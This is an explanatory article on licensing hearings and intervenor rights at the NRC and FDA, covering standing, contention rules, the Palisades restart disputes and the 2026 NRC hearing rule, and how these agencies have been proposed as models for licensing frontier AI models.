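# Licensing hearings and intervenor rights in nuclear and drug approval as models for AI

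## What a licensing hearing is, and why it is proposed for AI

In the United States, a company must get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a nuclear reactor, and approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new drug. Staff at both agencies do most of the work, reviewing what the applicant has filed and asking for more information. Congress also created a right to a hearing in both systems. A licensing hearing is a proceeding in which an agency takes evidence and argument on whether to grant, refuse or withdraw a particular licence or approval. The parties to a hearing have formal rights, such as the right to file evidence and to appeal, that someone who only submits a comment does not have.

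Since 2023, company executives, senators and academics have proposed one or the other of these agencies as a template for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law requires the two agencies to hear from very different people, so copying the NRC could affect people other than the developer quite differently from copying the FDA.

### Deciding a case and making a rule

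An agency can write a general rule (rulemaking) or decide a single case (adjudication). A rule might cap the radiation that any reactor may release in normal operation, while an adjudication decides whether a particular company may build a reactor on a particular site. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies work, places licensing under adjudication. Its definition of "agency action" (text on GovInfo) includes rules, licences and denials of licences.

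In ordinary rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, anybody may comment, and the agency responds to the main points when it issues the final text. An adjudication has specific parties, and the decision binds them. The choice between the two affects what objectors can contest. Once an agency has settled a question by rule, it can normally apply the answer in later cases without reopening the question, so a resident who thinks the radiation limit is too lax will get little from a hearing on whether one reactor stays under it. But a general rule can't establish whether a fault runs beneath a particular site or whether a particular drug trial was sound. A licensing system for AI would divide in the same way. The regulator could set by rule which models need testing and what results disqualify them, but it would decide by adjudication whether one company's model had passed.

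Hearings differ in how closely they resemble trials. In a trial-type hearing, witnesses testify, opponents cross-examine them, and a presiding officer decides based on the resulting record. The parties can often obtain documents from one another beforehand. In a paper hearing, the parties exchange written evidence and argument, and the agency decides from the file, sometimes after oral argument by the lawyers.

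A dispute over an animal drug called Proban shows why the difference between written submissions and a trial-type hearing can matter. According to OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, the manufacturer wanted to sell Proban over the counter and sent the FDA numerous sworn statements from experts who disputed an agency director's conclusions. In September 1977 the head of the FDA refused the application without holding a hearing, and the company asked a court to send the case back for a trial-type hearing. The company had already made its case in writing, but live testimony would have let its lawyers question the agency's experts. Such questioning is most useful when the disagreement depends on a witness's judgement or on assumptions that a written report does not spell out. When experts disagree about a calculation, an exchange of written replies may work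 as well and cost much less.

The rules for nuclear licensing hearings are still changing. In 2026 the NRC proposed to match the procedure to the kind of challenge, rather than always requiring formal procedures, and to finish evidentiary hearings within a few months. Independent legal and technical judges would still preside.

### The two statutes

The right to a hearing in nuclear licensing comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act. When the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence, it must hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and it must admit that person as a party. The applicant clearly has such an interest, and someone who lives nearby may too. The same requirement applies to transfers of control over a licence and to rules on what licensees may do, so the section covers both adjudication and rulemaking. A party other than the applicant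 or the agency's staff is called an intervenor.

Environmental Law Reporter (1974) describes an early case that began with a petition in November 1972. A public-interest group known as BPI and a man named Nodland claimed the right to intervene over a nuclear plant because, they said, Nodland and named members of the group lived in the zone that a major accident would gravely contaminate. They did not have to own a share in the plant or compete with it. Besides an interest, the Commission's rules require a specific and supported objection.

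Section 189a also requires the NRC to give thirty days' notice and hold a hearing, even if nobody requests one, before it issues a construction permit for a power reactor. Congress introduced this mandatory hearing in 1957 for facility licences generally. In 1962 it limited the requirement to construction permits, so that a plant that had been through one hearing could receive its operating licence without another unless an affected person requested one.

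Later amendments further loosened the link between hearing and permission. Since 1983 the Commission has been able to put a change to an operating licence into effect while a hearing request is pending, if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". In 1992 Congress set rules for combined licences, which authorise both construction and operation. Shortly before the operator loads fuel, an affected person has sixty days to request a hearing on whether the finished plant meets the criteria in its licence. The request must show that some criterion has not been or will not be met, and what danger would follow. If the Commission grants the hearing, it must allow the plant to run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Congress also explicitly let the Commission choose between formal and informal procedures for this hearing, which it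 did not do for section 189a hearings in general.

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The statute gives the decision to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the FDA acts for the Secretary. The system dates from 1938. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the Supreme Court described it as premarket clearance and noted that after amendments in 1962 it covered efficacy as well as safety.

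Within 180 days of receiving an application, or longer if the company agrees, the FDA must either approve the drug or give the applicant a notice of opportunity for hearing on whether the application is approvable. The applicant has thirty days to accept, and the hearing must then begin within ninety days unless both sides agree otherwise. Without extensions, the hearing therefore begins no later than about 300 days after filing. In practice, the FDA first sends a letter explaining what is preventing approval, and that letter is not a final refusal.

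The grounds for refusal put the burden of proof on the company. The FDA can refuse a drug without proving it dangerous if the tests were inadequate, if it has too little information to judge safety, or if the company lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Withdrawing an approval also requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The one exception is that the Secretary may suspend an approval at once, and offer an expedited hearing afterwards, if he finds an imminent hazard to public health. He may not delegate that power.

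Section 505 gives "the applicant" the right to a hearing and the right to appeal against a refusal or withdrawal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required the FDA to send its notice to companies that make or distribute identical, related or similar drugs, but these companies too have products to defend. Patients have no right under section 505 to demand a hearing, either before the FDA approves a drug they fear is unsafe or when it refuses a drug they badly want.

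A regulator can wrongly refuse an application or wrongly approve one. The drug hearing guards against wrongful refusal, since it becomes available when the agency proposes to refuse. The nuclear hearing is open to a disappointed applicant too, but also to a neighbour who thinks the agency is about to approve a reactor too easily. This difference makes some sense because a reactor's neighbours can be identified before construction and can avoid the risk only by moving away. A drug's future patients are mostly unknown at the time of approval, and each of them, with a doctor, can turn the drug down. This doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because the patients in a drug's clinical trials are easy to find.

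### What a hearing is for

People defend licensing hearings for several reasons, and a procedure that serves one may do little for another. The most obvious reason is accuracy. Opponents have a motive to look for mistakes that the applicant would rather not find and that overworked staff may miss, though whether they do find them is an empirical question. Another reason is fairness to the applicant, who may have spent years and a great deal of money on a project and ought to see and answer the case against it before the government shuts it down. The NRC cites both in saying that its streamlined process would keep hearings fair for all parties and their decisions accurate.

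Another purpose of a hearing is to give a voice to those at risk. Section 189a gives affected people a place in the proceeding, and a defender of this purpose would say they should have it even when their evidence changes nothing. This purpose can conflict with accuracy. An agency that cared only about accuracy might prefer to consult a few specialists in writing. To give affected people a voice, it would have to admit people who know the local river well but know little about reactor physics.

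A hearing also makes a record for courts. Judges reviewing a drug refusal under U.S. Code section 505 work from the record that the agency files. They must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and they will normally not consider an objection that the company failed to raise before the agency. The record therefore largely determines what a court can later correct. A hearing is also a check on the regulator, since staff who must explain their conclusions to others have a reason to take more care over them. The mandatory nuclear hearing is the clearest example, because it has no opposing party and examines only the work of the applicant and the staff. The U.S. Code also allows people from outside government to judge that work. The NRC may appoint them to three-member licensing boards, which have one member qualified in running administrative proceedings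 and two chosen for technical or other expertise.

### How the two agencies became models for AI

The comparison with AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee heard Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, saying that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear plant, because a commission governs how it is built and licenses it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it.

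In his fuller answer, reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. His nuclear precedent, unlike Graham's, was the United Nations' nuclear agency, the Associated Press (2023) reported. That agency inspects nuclear material and sets standards, but it does not license power stations, and neighbours cannot demand a hearing before it.

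Marcus used drug approval as his model, telling the senators that independent scientists should have access to AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. He also asked for an agency that could recall systems it found to be flawed. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with both men. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular high-risk uses of AI. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology itself, she said she did not think so.

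The industry's enthusiasm did not last. Two years later, Fortune (2025) described a very different tone from Altman before the Senate, where he now asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". By then researchers had taken up the idea of licensing. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a developer should need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all.

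In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) proposed a stricter version of the general idea, which they called approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step, such as release. The appeal is that testing and the veto reinforce each other. Because the regulator sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, the firm has reason to test more, and because it will need approval for later products, it has reason to behave well. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that large technology firms can budget for fines, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug that fails to win approval.

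Carpenter and Ezell and the AI Now Institute all doubt that the FDA model can be applied to AI in full. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a molecule is easy to identify as the thing being regulated, but a frontier model is not. They add that nobody has a reliable list of what could go wrong with a frontier model, as toxicologists more or less have for a drug. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit particular applications of AI much better than the general models underneath them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing outright, warn of technological stagnation. The AI Now Institute also asks whether a licensing scheme of the sort Microsoft lobbied for would bring stronger scrutiny or favour the companies that already dominate. The right to demand a hearing matters to that concern because, under a rule like section 505, neither rivals nor the public could use a hearing to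 contest an easy approval.

Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, does not require a hearing. A regulator could demand tests, read the results and grant or withhold permission without hearing from anyone but the developer. Graham's comparison was also about the need for permission. Borrowing from the NRC or the FDA therefore involves deciding both whether to give the regulator a veto and who may argue over its use. The 2023 debate was mostly about the veto.

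As of early October 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to hold a licence before releasing an AI model. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a negotiators' draft that included a power to block unsafe models. The same week, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the House bills it covered had reached the floor.

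## Who may intervene in a reactor licensing case

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC decide what an affected person must file to obtain a hearing. The NRC requires standing (a personal stake in the outcome) and at least one admissible contention (a specific, supported objection to the application). For people who live near a reactor, the contention requirement is harder to meet. In disputes over restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, licensing boards twice accepted in 2025 that the objectors had standing but still refused them a hearing.

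### From notice to ruling

Once NRC staff accept an application for review, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, announcing the chance to request a hearing and the deadline for doing so. Objectors have normally had 60 days, or 20 if the application is to transfer a licence to another company. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), published in March, proposed keeping 60 days for the most complex applications but allowing 45 for most others and 30 for the simplest.

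Within that time the objector files a petition. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in its comments on the proposal that the rules then in force required a single filing to cover both standing and contentions. The NRC's chief administrative judge appoints a licensing board. The applicant and the NRC's staff usually have 25 days to answer, and the petitioner has seven days to reply. The board may hear oral argument before it rules. If the board denies the entire petition, the petitioner can appeal to the Commission, which has up to five members and heads the agency.

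The petition has to be nearly complete when the objector files it. In 2004, in a case about a uranium enrichment plant, the Commission wrote that its rules require "a level of discipline and preparedness" from petitioners, who must study the public material and set out their claims at the start. In 2006 it held that a petitioner may not use the reply to add new documents in support of a contention. A petitioner who files a contention later must show good cause, which in practice means new and materially different information. Boards have usually allowed thirty days from the date that information appears.

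Deadline extensions are also supposed to be rare. When the NRC revised its hearing rules in *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012), it explained that good cause for more time meant something extraordinary and outside the parties' control, such as illness or bad weather. The NRC has since admitted that it often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, including the complexity of reactor applications and lawyers' commitments in other cases.

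Someone who can't or doesn't want to become a party may still ask to make a short statement to the board. The board does not treat the statement as evidence, and the speaker gains no right to question witnesses or appeal.

### Standing

The NRC borrows its test for standing from the federal courts. The petitioner must describe a concrete injury and show that the proposed licence could cause it and that a decision in the petitioner's favour could prevent it. The injury must also affect an interest that the Atomic Energy Act or environmental law protects. A neighbour's health and property qualify, but the Commission has long held that a customer's worry about electricity bills does not.

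Most neighbours of a reactor would find it hard to prove that it could injure them, since serious accidents are very unlikely. In cases about building or operating a power reactor, the NRC therefore presumes that people have standing if they live or regularly spend time within about fifty miles of it. They don't have to describe how an accident would happen or how radiation would reach them. A circle of that radius covers nearly 8,000 square miles, so millions of people can have standing when a plant is near a city.

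When a company wants to amend an existing licence, the presumption applies only if the change obviously creates a greater potential for harm beyond the site. Otherwise the neighbour must explain how that particular change could cause an injury. For facilities that handle less dangerous material, boards look at the nature of the activity and often expect the petitioner to live much closer.

An organisation can claim standing through an injury of its own, but most claim it through their members. To do this, the group must identify at least one member who would have standing and has authorised it to act for them, and the case must relate to the group's purpose. The location of the group's office matters much less. When five groups sought a hearing on the Palisades restart in 2024, the agency's staff argued in NRC (2024) that Beyond Nuclear, Don't Waste Michigan and Michigan Safe Energy Future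 had failed to establish standing. The staff accepted the standing of the other two, Three Mile Island Alert, based in Pennsylvania, and the Nuclear Energy Information Service, based in Chicago. The board found that all five had standing.

Governments can intervene more easily. A state, local government or federally recognised tribe need not show anything further to establish standing if the reactor is within its boundaries, but it must still submit an admissible contention to become a party. If it has no such contention, it can ask to take part in a contested hearing only if another petitioner has obtained the hearing. It may then, without taking a side, offer evidence, question witnesses where the procedure allows questioning, and seek review.

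The NRC's rules have also let a board admit a petitioner who lacks standing but could help it reach a sound decision. In its 2026 proposal to abolish this discretionary intervention, the NRC could find only two cases since 2004 in which a board had granted it. In one, over the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository, the petitioner had standing anyway. In the other, the Commission reversed the board. An outside scientist with useful knowledge but no home near the reactor has therefore had little chance of becoming a party except by working for someone who lives there.

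### What a contention must contain

In an ordinary licensing case, a contention has to meet six of the requirements in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Subpart C—Rules of General Applicability*), and a board can reject it for missing any one of the six.

- The petitioner must state the specific issue of law or fact. "The plant is unsafe" is too vague, but a board could decide whether the application underestimates how high floodwater would rise at the site.
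- The petitioner must briefly explain the basis for the objection.
- The issue must be within the scope of the case. An objection to the way a plant stores its old fuel would not normally belong in a case about changing its turbine.
- The issue must be material, which means that it bears on a finding the NRC must make before it can grant the request.
- The petitioner must give the facts or expert opinions that support the objection and identify the documents behind them.
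- The petitioner must show a genuine dispute with the applicant by pointing to the disputed parts of the application and saying why they are wrong. If the application leaves out something that the law requires, the petitioner must identify the gap.

A seventh requirement applies only to the hearing on whether a finished plant meets the criteria in its combined licence.

The last item on the list covers two kinds of objection. A contention of omission alleges that the application lacks required information, such as any analysis of a particular flood, while a contention of adequacy alleges that the analysis is there but wrong. An applicant can resolve a contention of omission by supplying the missing analysis. An objector who thinks the new analysis is poor must then file a new contention on time, with reasons and support.

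At this stage the board decides only whether there is enough of a dispute to justify a hearing, not whether the petitioner is right. In practice the two questions can be difficult to separate, because the board has to read an expert's opinion critically to judge whether the expert has given reasons for it.

Another provision, section 2.335, prohibits anyone from attacking an NRC regulation in an individual case. A neighbour who thinks the radiation limit is too lax can ask the Commission to change the rule for everyone, or seek a waiver by showing that, because of special circumstances, applying the rule in this case would defeat its purpose. Certified reactor designs have similar protection. Someone who lives beside a proposed plant of a certified design needs a waiver to reopen design issues that the NRC has settled. This saves the agency from hearing the same argument at every site, but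 a person may lose the chance to object years before learning that a reactor is coming.

### The rule of 1989 and its limits

Objectors needed contentions long before 1989. In the 1974 BPI case, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that section 189a gives nobody an automatic right to intervene and that the agency could require petitioners to specify their objections. For years, though, petitioners only had to set out the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity and did not have to produce evidence. In a 1980 case over the proposed Allens Creek reactor in Texas, an NRC appeal board admitted a contention that a farm growing marine plants for fuel would be a better source of energy. It held that the petitioner did not need to prove this for the contention to be admitted.

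In August 1989, the Commission added the requirements for supporting facts or expert opinion and for a genuine dispute tied to the application, so that boards would admit only issues that justified what the rule called an "inquiry in depth". Ten years later, in a decision about the Oconee plant, the Commission recalled that boards had been admitting contentions based on little more than speculation. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), which rewrote the procedures to fit hearings to different kinds of case, also required petitioners to include their contentions in the petition. Previously, they could file them some time after it.

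Two D.C. Circuit decisions, both called *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, show how far the agency can restrict licensing hearings. The 1984 case concerned emergency drills. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants and local authorities to rehearse their response to an accident, and it considered the results before allowing a reactor to run at full power. In 1982 it adopted a rule that excluded those results from the licensing hearing. The court struck the rule down. It reasoned that the NRC could choose which issues were material to its licensing decision, but that section 189a entitled affected people to a hearing on those issues, including the drills if the agency relied on them.

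In 1990 the same court upheld the stricter contention rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule demanded evidence before petitioners could obtain documents from the applicant, and that it would shut out problems that emerged only after the NRC's staff published its safety and environmental reviews. The court found nothing in the Act that prevented the agency from setting such a threshold. But it was judging the rule as written, and it left room for a later challenge if the NRC applied the rule in a way that kept a material issue from being heard.

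The decisions are compatible because the 1982 rule barred neighbours from contesting a failed drill in the hearing, however good their evidence, while the 1989 rule lets them contest almost any fact about the plant if they offer some support at the outset. The 1984 decision also helps explain why the ban on attacking regulations survives, since a rulemaking can settle a dose limit but not whether one county's drill went well.

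### The Palisades petitions

Entergy, the previous owner of Palisades, shut the reactor permanently in May 2022 and then transferred the licences to Holtec. According to the NRC, Holtec's plan to restart the plant involved four licence amendment requests and a related request for an exemption from the rules. The five groups filed a petition with seven contentions on 7 October 2024.

The NRC's staff opposed most of the petition. Citing several of the requirements in section 2.309, the staff argued that most of the contentions were immaterial, lacked adequate support or failed to raise a genuine dispute. They also objected that many of the arguments were outside the scope of the case or challenged NRC regulations and processes. But they thought part of one contention was admissible as a contention of omission.

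The board heard argument on 12 February 2025 and ruled on 31 March, almost six months after the petition. It admitted none of the seven contentions, including the one that the staff had partly supported. According to the groups' appeal, published by Three Mile Island Alert, the judges disagreed about the first contention, which challenged the exemption. Section 189a does not mention exemptions, so an objector must show that the exemption falls within the scope of the amendment case before anybody considers whether Holtec deserved it. The groups also asked to file new and amended contentions, and the board ruled on these in June in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2025). The groups appealed against both rulings.

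A separate dispute concerned the plant's steam generators, the heat exchangers in which water from the reactor boils other water to drive the turbine. Holtec wanted to repair damaged tubes by fitting sleeves inside them, which required another amendment. The NRC published its notice on 15 April 2025. The sixtieth day fell on a Saturday, and the same groups filed the following Monday, 16 June. This time they made one contention, that the agency should deny the amendment and make Holtec replace the generators. On 5 August, the NRC board found that the groups had standing but that their contention was inadmissible, and it closed the case.

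The groups' lawyers, Taylor and Lodge (2025), appealed to the Commission. On 22 October the staff reported their final finding that the change involved no significant hazards consideration, and on 30 October they issued the amendment. NRC records show that the appeal was still pending. Under the 1983 change to the Act, the staff could have issued the amendment even if the board had admitted the contention.

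The two petitions had different weaknesses. The restart petition was broad, and the staff could object that parts of it belonged in a rulemaking or another case. The staff were willing to admit only a narrow part, which alleged a gap in Holtec's filings. The steam generator petition was much more focused and addressed the substance of the repair plan, but it still failed. A petitioner who wants a company to do something else, such as buy new equipment, must still identify what is wrong with the company's request.

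There seems to be no reliable published count of admissions, and two failures at one plant are too few to give a rate. A meaningful count would be hard to make because the restart petition could count as one failure or as seven, and there are few cases. The list of rulings in NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel (ASLBP)* reaches only number eight for 2025, and at least four of those concern Palisades. The agency says that objectors challenge only a small number of reactor licence amendments. A low rate of admission could mean either that boards are too strict or that petitions are weak.

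### What the 2026 rule changed

The NRC published its final hearing rule on 3 November 2026, for proceedings that it announces on or after 3 December. Most of the rule is about speeding up hearings, with a target of about a year for most cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Accounts of how the rule affects the admissibility of contentions seem inconsistent. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the standard for members of the public had not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). But a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review (2026) refers to "clarified contention admissibility requirements".

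Both descriptions are fair. The National Law Review analysis, citing the published rule, shows that the NRC did not change the requirements for standing or raise the basic standard for contentions. But a petition must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention and label the contention as one of omission or adequacy.

The March proposal contained the same two changes, which the NRC said refined the criteria without raising them. The NRC tied the duty to name a legal requirement to the existing materiality test. It said that boards and parties had wasted effort working out whether a contention rested on safety law or environmental law, and that when petitioners did not specify whether they were alleging an omission or an error, everyone else had to answer both.

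A lawyer would probably have supplied this information anyway, since it is hard to show that an issue is material without knowing which requirement it affects. The change matters more to petitioners without lawyers. If a resident describes a real hazard but cites the wrong regulation, the applicant can now point to one more formal defect. The effect will depend on whether boards let petitioners correct such mistakes. The Commission has given petitioners without lawyers some latitude, but has expected them to follow its rules.

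The final rule is milder than the proposal in ways that matter to objectors. The NRC had proposed that only lawyers could represent organisations, but it dropped the idea after public comments. It also gave up a plan to have the parties exchange evidence and argue the merits of contentions before the board decided whether to admit them. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) had interpreted the proposal as requiring "more clearly defined and substantiated contentions". The final rule kept the requirement for clearer definition.

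### Is the gate too strict?

Supporters of a strict rule want hearings to focus on disputes that could affect the decision. A hearing takes time from the engineers reviewing the application, and the applicant pays for delay whether or not the objection has merit. Without a threshold, an opponent could allege a long list of defects, use the hearing to obtain the applicant's documents, and search them for something to complain about. Requiring objectors to cite the application also makes them read it. The NRC said in 1989 that petitioners did not have to prove their case at the outset and that even a single fact or expert opinion might be enough.

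Opponents reply that the order of events is unfair. The parties do not have to disclose their documents until a board admits a contention, so a petitioner has to find support in public records, usually with an expert's help and within sixty days. That may be enough to expose a bad assumption in the application, but it is much less likely to expose a problem recorded only in the company's internal calculations, arguably where an outside check would be most valuable. After the restart ruling, the groups' lawyer Terry Lodge asked how the public was supposed to take part in "these life and death decisions", according to Beyond Nuclear's *Palisades ASLB Rejects All Environmental, Safety, & Health Contentions; Watchdogs Vow Appeal* (2025). The groups had an expert witness, the engineer Arnie Gundersen, but still did not get a hearing on the merits.

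The rule does allow some early access. According to NRC records, a board in the steam generator case issued a protective order on 19 May 2025 covering certain sensitive information, four weeks before the groups filed their petition. Such orders let outsiders use restricted material if they agree to protect it. They are much less helpful for documents that have never left the company than for those the agency already holds.

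A strict admission standard also saves less work than it might seem to. The restart board took 71 pages to explain why there would be no hearing on the merits, and the NRC concedes that the admission stage takes "a great deal of time and effort". Some of the argument that a hearing would have contained happens earlier, without witnesses. A rejected petitioner loses the chance to go to court as well as the hearing, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that only those admitted as parties may challenge an NRC licensing order there. The ruling, described in Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, excluded, among others, Fasken, a Texas landowner whose petition the NRC had rejected.

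The objection about disclosure is the stronger one, but its strength depends on how much the agency publishes. A reactor application includes long safety and environmental reports, most of which anyone can read, and a competent engineer can find errors in them without the company's help. If an AI regulator kept developers' test results and safety arguments confidential, the same contention rule would require outsiders to dispute documents they had never seen.

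## How a contested nuclear hearing runs

Suppose a licensing board has admitted a contention that a reactor application underestimates how high floodwater would rise at the site. The neighbour who raised it is now an intervenor, with the right to receive documents, file evidence and appeal. The company must defend its flood estimate before judges who played no part in the staff's review. Most of the hearing procedure dates from 2004 and still governs cases the NRC announced before 3 December 2026. The rule for later cases mainly changes how soon the hearing starts, how long it lasts and which documents the parties must exchange.

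### The judges

The three judges come from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, a body within the NRC. For the flood dispute, the chief judge might pick a lawyer, a hydrologist and a nuclear engineer. The board can then test an expert's calculation itself, while a court would normally leave that to the opposing lawyers.

The judges are independent of the agency's staff, but not of the agency. The staff are usually a party to the case and may not privately discuss the disputed issues with the board. A party who suspects a judge of bias can ask the judge to withdraw, and if the judge refuses, the Commission reviews that decision. But the board must apply the NRC's regulations and follow the Commission's earlier decisions, and the Commission can overturn the board's ruling.

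The Commission could hear cases itself, and until now it has done so when someone contested the transfer of a licence to another company. In March 2026 the NRC proposed giving those cases to boards too, citing the boards' independence, expertise and freedom to concentrate on hearings. The final rule made the change, according to the National Law Review analysis.

### Documents and secrets

Under the general hearing rules in the eCFR, the parties must start disclosing documents within thirty days of the order granting the hearing. Each party must name the experts whose opinions it relies on and provide or describe the relevant documents it holds. It must also list any documents it is withholding as privileged, such as a lawyer's advice, and update its disclosures as the case goes on. The staff have had separate disclosure duties, including providing a hearing file with the application and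 related correspondence.

These duties replace most of what American lawyers call discovery. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, each side can send the other written questions and examine its witnesses under oath before trial. An intervenor in an informal NRC hearing generally can't do either. The flood intervenor should get the company's relevant calculations without having to ask for each one, but can't make the engineer who did them answer questions before the hearing.

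Some of the documents will be sensitive, such as a flood study that contains a contractor's trade secrets or a drawing of the plant's defences that could help an attacker. A protective order can give the intervenor's lawyers and experts access, but to see detailed security information they must also show that they need it and pass a background check. The public may see only a redacted version of the evidence, but the intervenor can still use the full version to argue its case.

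The contention may never reach a hearing. The applicant can correct the flood analysis or settle with the intervenor. A party can also seek summary disposition, the NRC's version of summary judgment, by arguing that no material fact is genuinely in dispute. The board should refuse if the experts still disagree about something that could affect the result.

### Testimony and questions

Under the informal procedure in Subpart L of the NRC's rules (published on eCFR), the parties submit most of their evidence in writing. Each party files a statement of its position and its witnesses' testimony, with supporting documents, and then responds to the others' filings. For example, the company's hydrologist might explain why a certain storm is the worst the site must withstand, and the intervenor's expert might reply that the hydrologist's model omits an upstream dam.

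The parties can also suggest questions for the judges to ask. They send these to the board in confidence so that the witnesses cannot rehearse their answers. An oral hearing follows unless the parties agree to do without one. There, the judges question the witnesses, often choosing from the suggestions and adding their own questions.

A party who wants to cross-examine a witness directly must file a motion with a plan of the questioning. The board grants the motion only if cross-examination is necessary for an adequate record. This right is much narrower than the one a lawyer has in court. A good cross-examiner adapts to each answer, which isn't possible with a list of questions written beforehand. But a judge who understands hydrology may notice an evasive answer that a lawyer would miss.

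The NRC kept a more formal procedure for disputes that depend on whether someone is believable. In a reactor case, the board can use it if the contention involves a past event and an eyewitness's credibility is likely to be disputed, or if a party's motive or intent matters. A claim that a manager falsified inspection records could qualify, but a dispute over which of two flood models to use almost certainly would not. The formal procedure gives the parties wider discovery and lets their lawyers cross-examine witnesses. In *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), the NRC trimmed its formal hearing rules, saying that some conflicted with statutes or duplicated them.

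### The decision and the appeal

The applicant normally has the burden of proof. The intervenor must bring enough evidence to put the flood estimate in question, but does not have to prove that the plant will flood. If the evidence is evenly balanced on a point the applicant must establish, the applicant should lose on that point. This burden can be lighter than it sounds, because the staff have usually finished their review by the time of a traditional hearing. If they found the application acceptable, the intervenor faces both the applicant's experts and the staff's.

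The board then issues an initial decision, a written ruling with its findings of fact and its reasons. It can reject the contention, find that the application falls short, or require a licence condition. A decision for the intervenor therefore doesn't always stop the project. The company might instead have to raise a wall or recalculate the flood and show the staff the result.

The losing party has had 25 days to petition the Commission for review. The Commission can decline the case. Reasons to take it include a clearly wrong finding of fact, a legal conclusion that departs from precedent, or a procedural error that harmed a party. If the Commission neither acts within 120 days nor extends the time, the petition automatically fails. The 2026 rule shortens the appeal process, but the Commission still makes the agency's final decision.

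The NRC can sometimes issue a licence before the hearing and any appeal are over, depending on what the company has asked for. It must wait for the board to decide the admitted contentions before it issues a permit to build a reactor or an ordinary licence to operate one. It doesn't have to wait for the appeal, because the board's decision normally takes effect at once. The 1983 exception for changes without significant hazards lets the staff approve many amendments to existing licences while the hearing is still going on. The staff can also issue many licences for nuclear materials before a hearing ends. An intervenor can request a stay, which would suspend the staff's action, but must usually show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

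If the board later agrees with the intervenor about an amendment already in effect, it can still order a remedy, but by then the company may have installed the equipment and restarted the plant. The right to a hearing gives opponents much more influence over a new reactor than over most changes to an existing one.

### From trials to informal hearings

Reactor hearings used to look much more like civil trials. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, once believed the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings in every case. The NRC came to think informal hearings were enough for everything except licences to build and operate uranium enrichment plants.

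The legal argument depended largely on the phrase "on the record." The Administrative Procedure Act requires a formal hearing when another statute requires an agency to decide a case "on the record" after an opportunity for a hearing. Section 189a requires a hearing but does not include those words. The NRC concluded that Congress had left the form of the hearing to the agency.

In June 1998 the Commission asked its lawyers how it could use informal procedures more, according to its general counsel (Cyr 2000, *Proposed Rule Revising 10 CFR Part 2*). That August it issued a policy statement urging boards to manage cases more tightly. In the 2000 paper, Cyr sought permission to propose new rules, and in January 2004 the NRC adopted a final version that made the informal procedure normal in reactor cases. The agency expected many applications to build new plants and renew old licences, and it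 wanted everyone to spend less time and money on litigation that added little to the record.

Citizens Awareness Network (2004), a non-profit group, challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The National Whistleblower Center and a group concerned with the Zion plant in Illinois joined its side, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, joined the NRC's. The challengers argued that the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings and that a hearing without full discovery or a general right to cross-examine did not qualify. They also said the NRC had not justified abandoning a procedure it had used for decades.

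In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the court upheld the rule without deciding whether section 189a requires a formal hearing, because it found that the new procedure met the Administrative Procedure Act's standard for formal hearings anyway. The Act gives parties no right to discovery, though the NRC still required them to disclose a good deal. The Act also guarantees only as much cross-examination as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires. The NRC told the court that its own test, whether cross-examination was necessary for an adequate record, meant the same thing.

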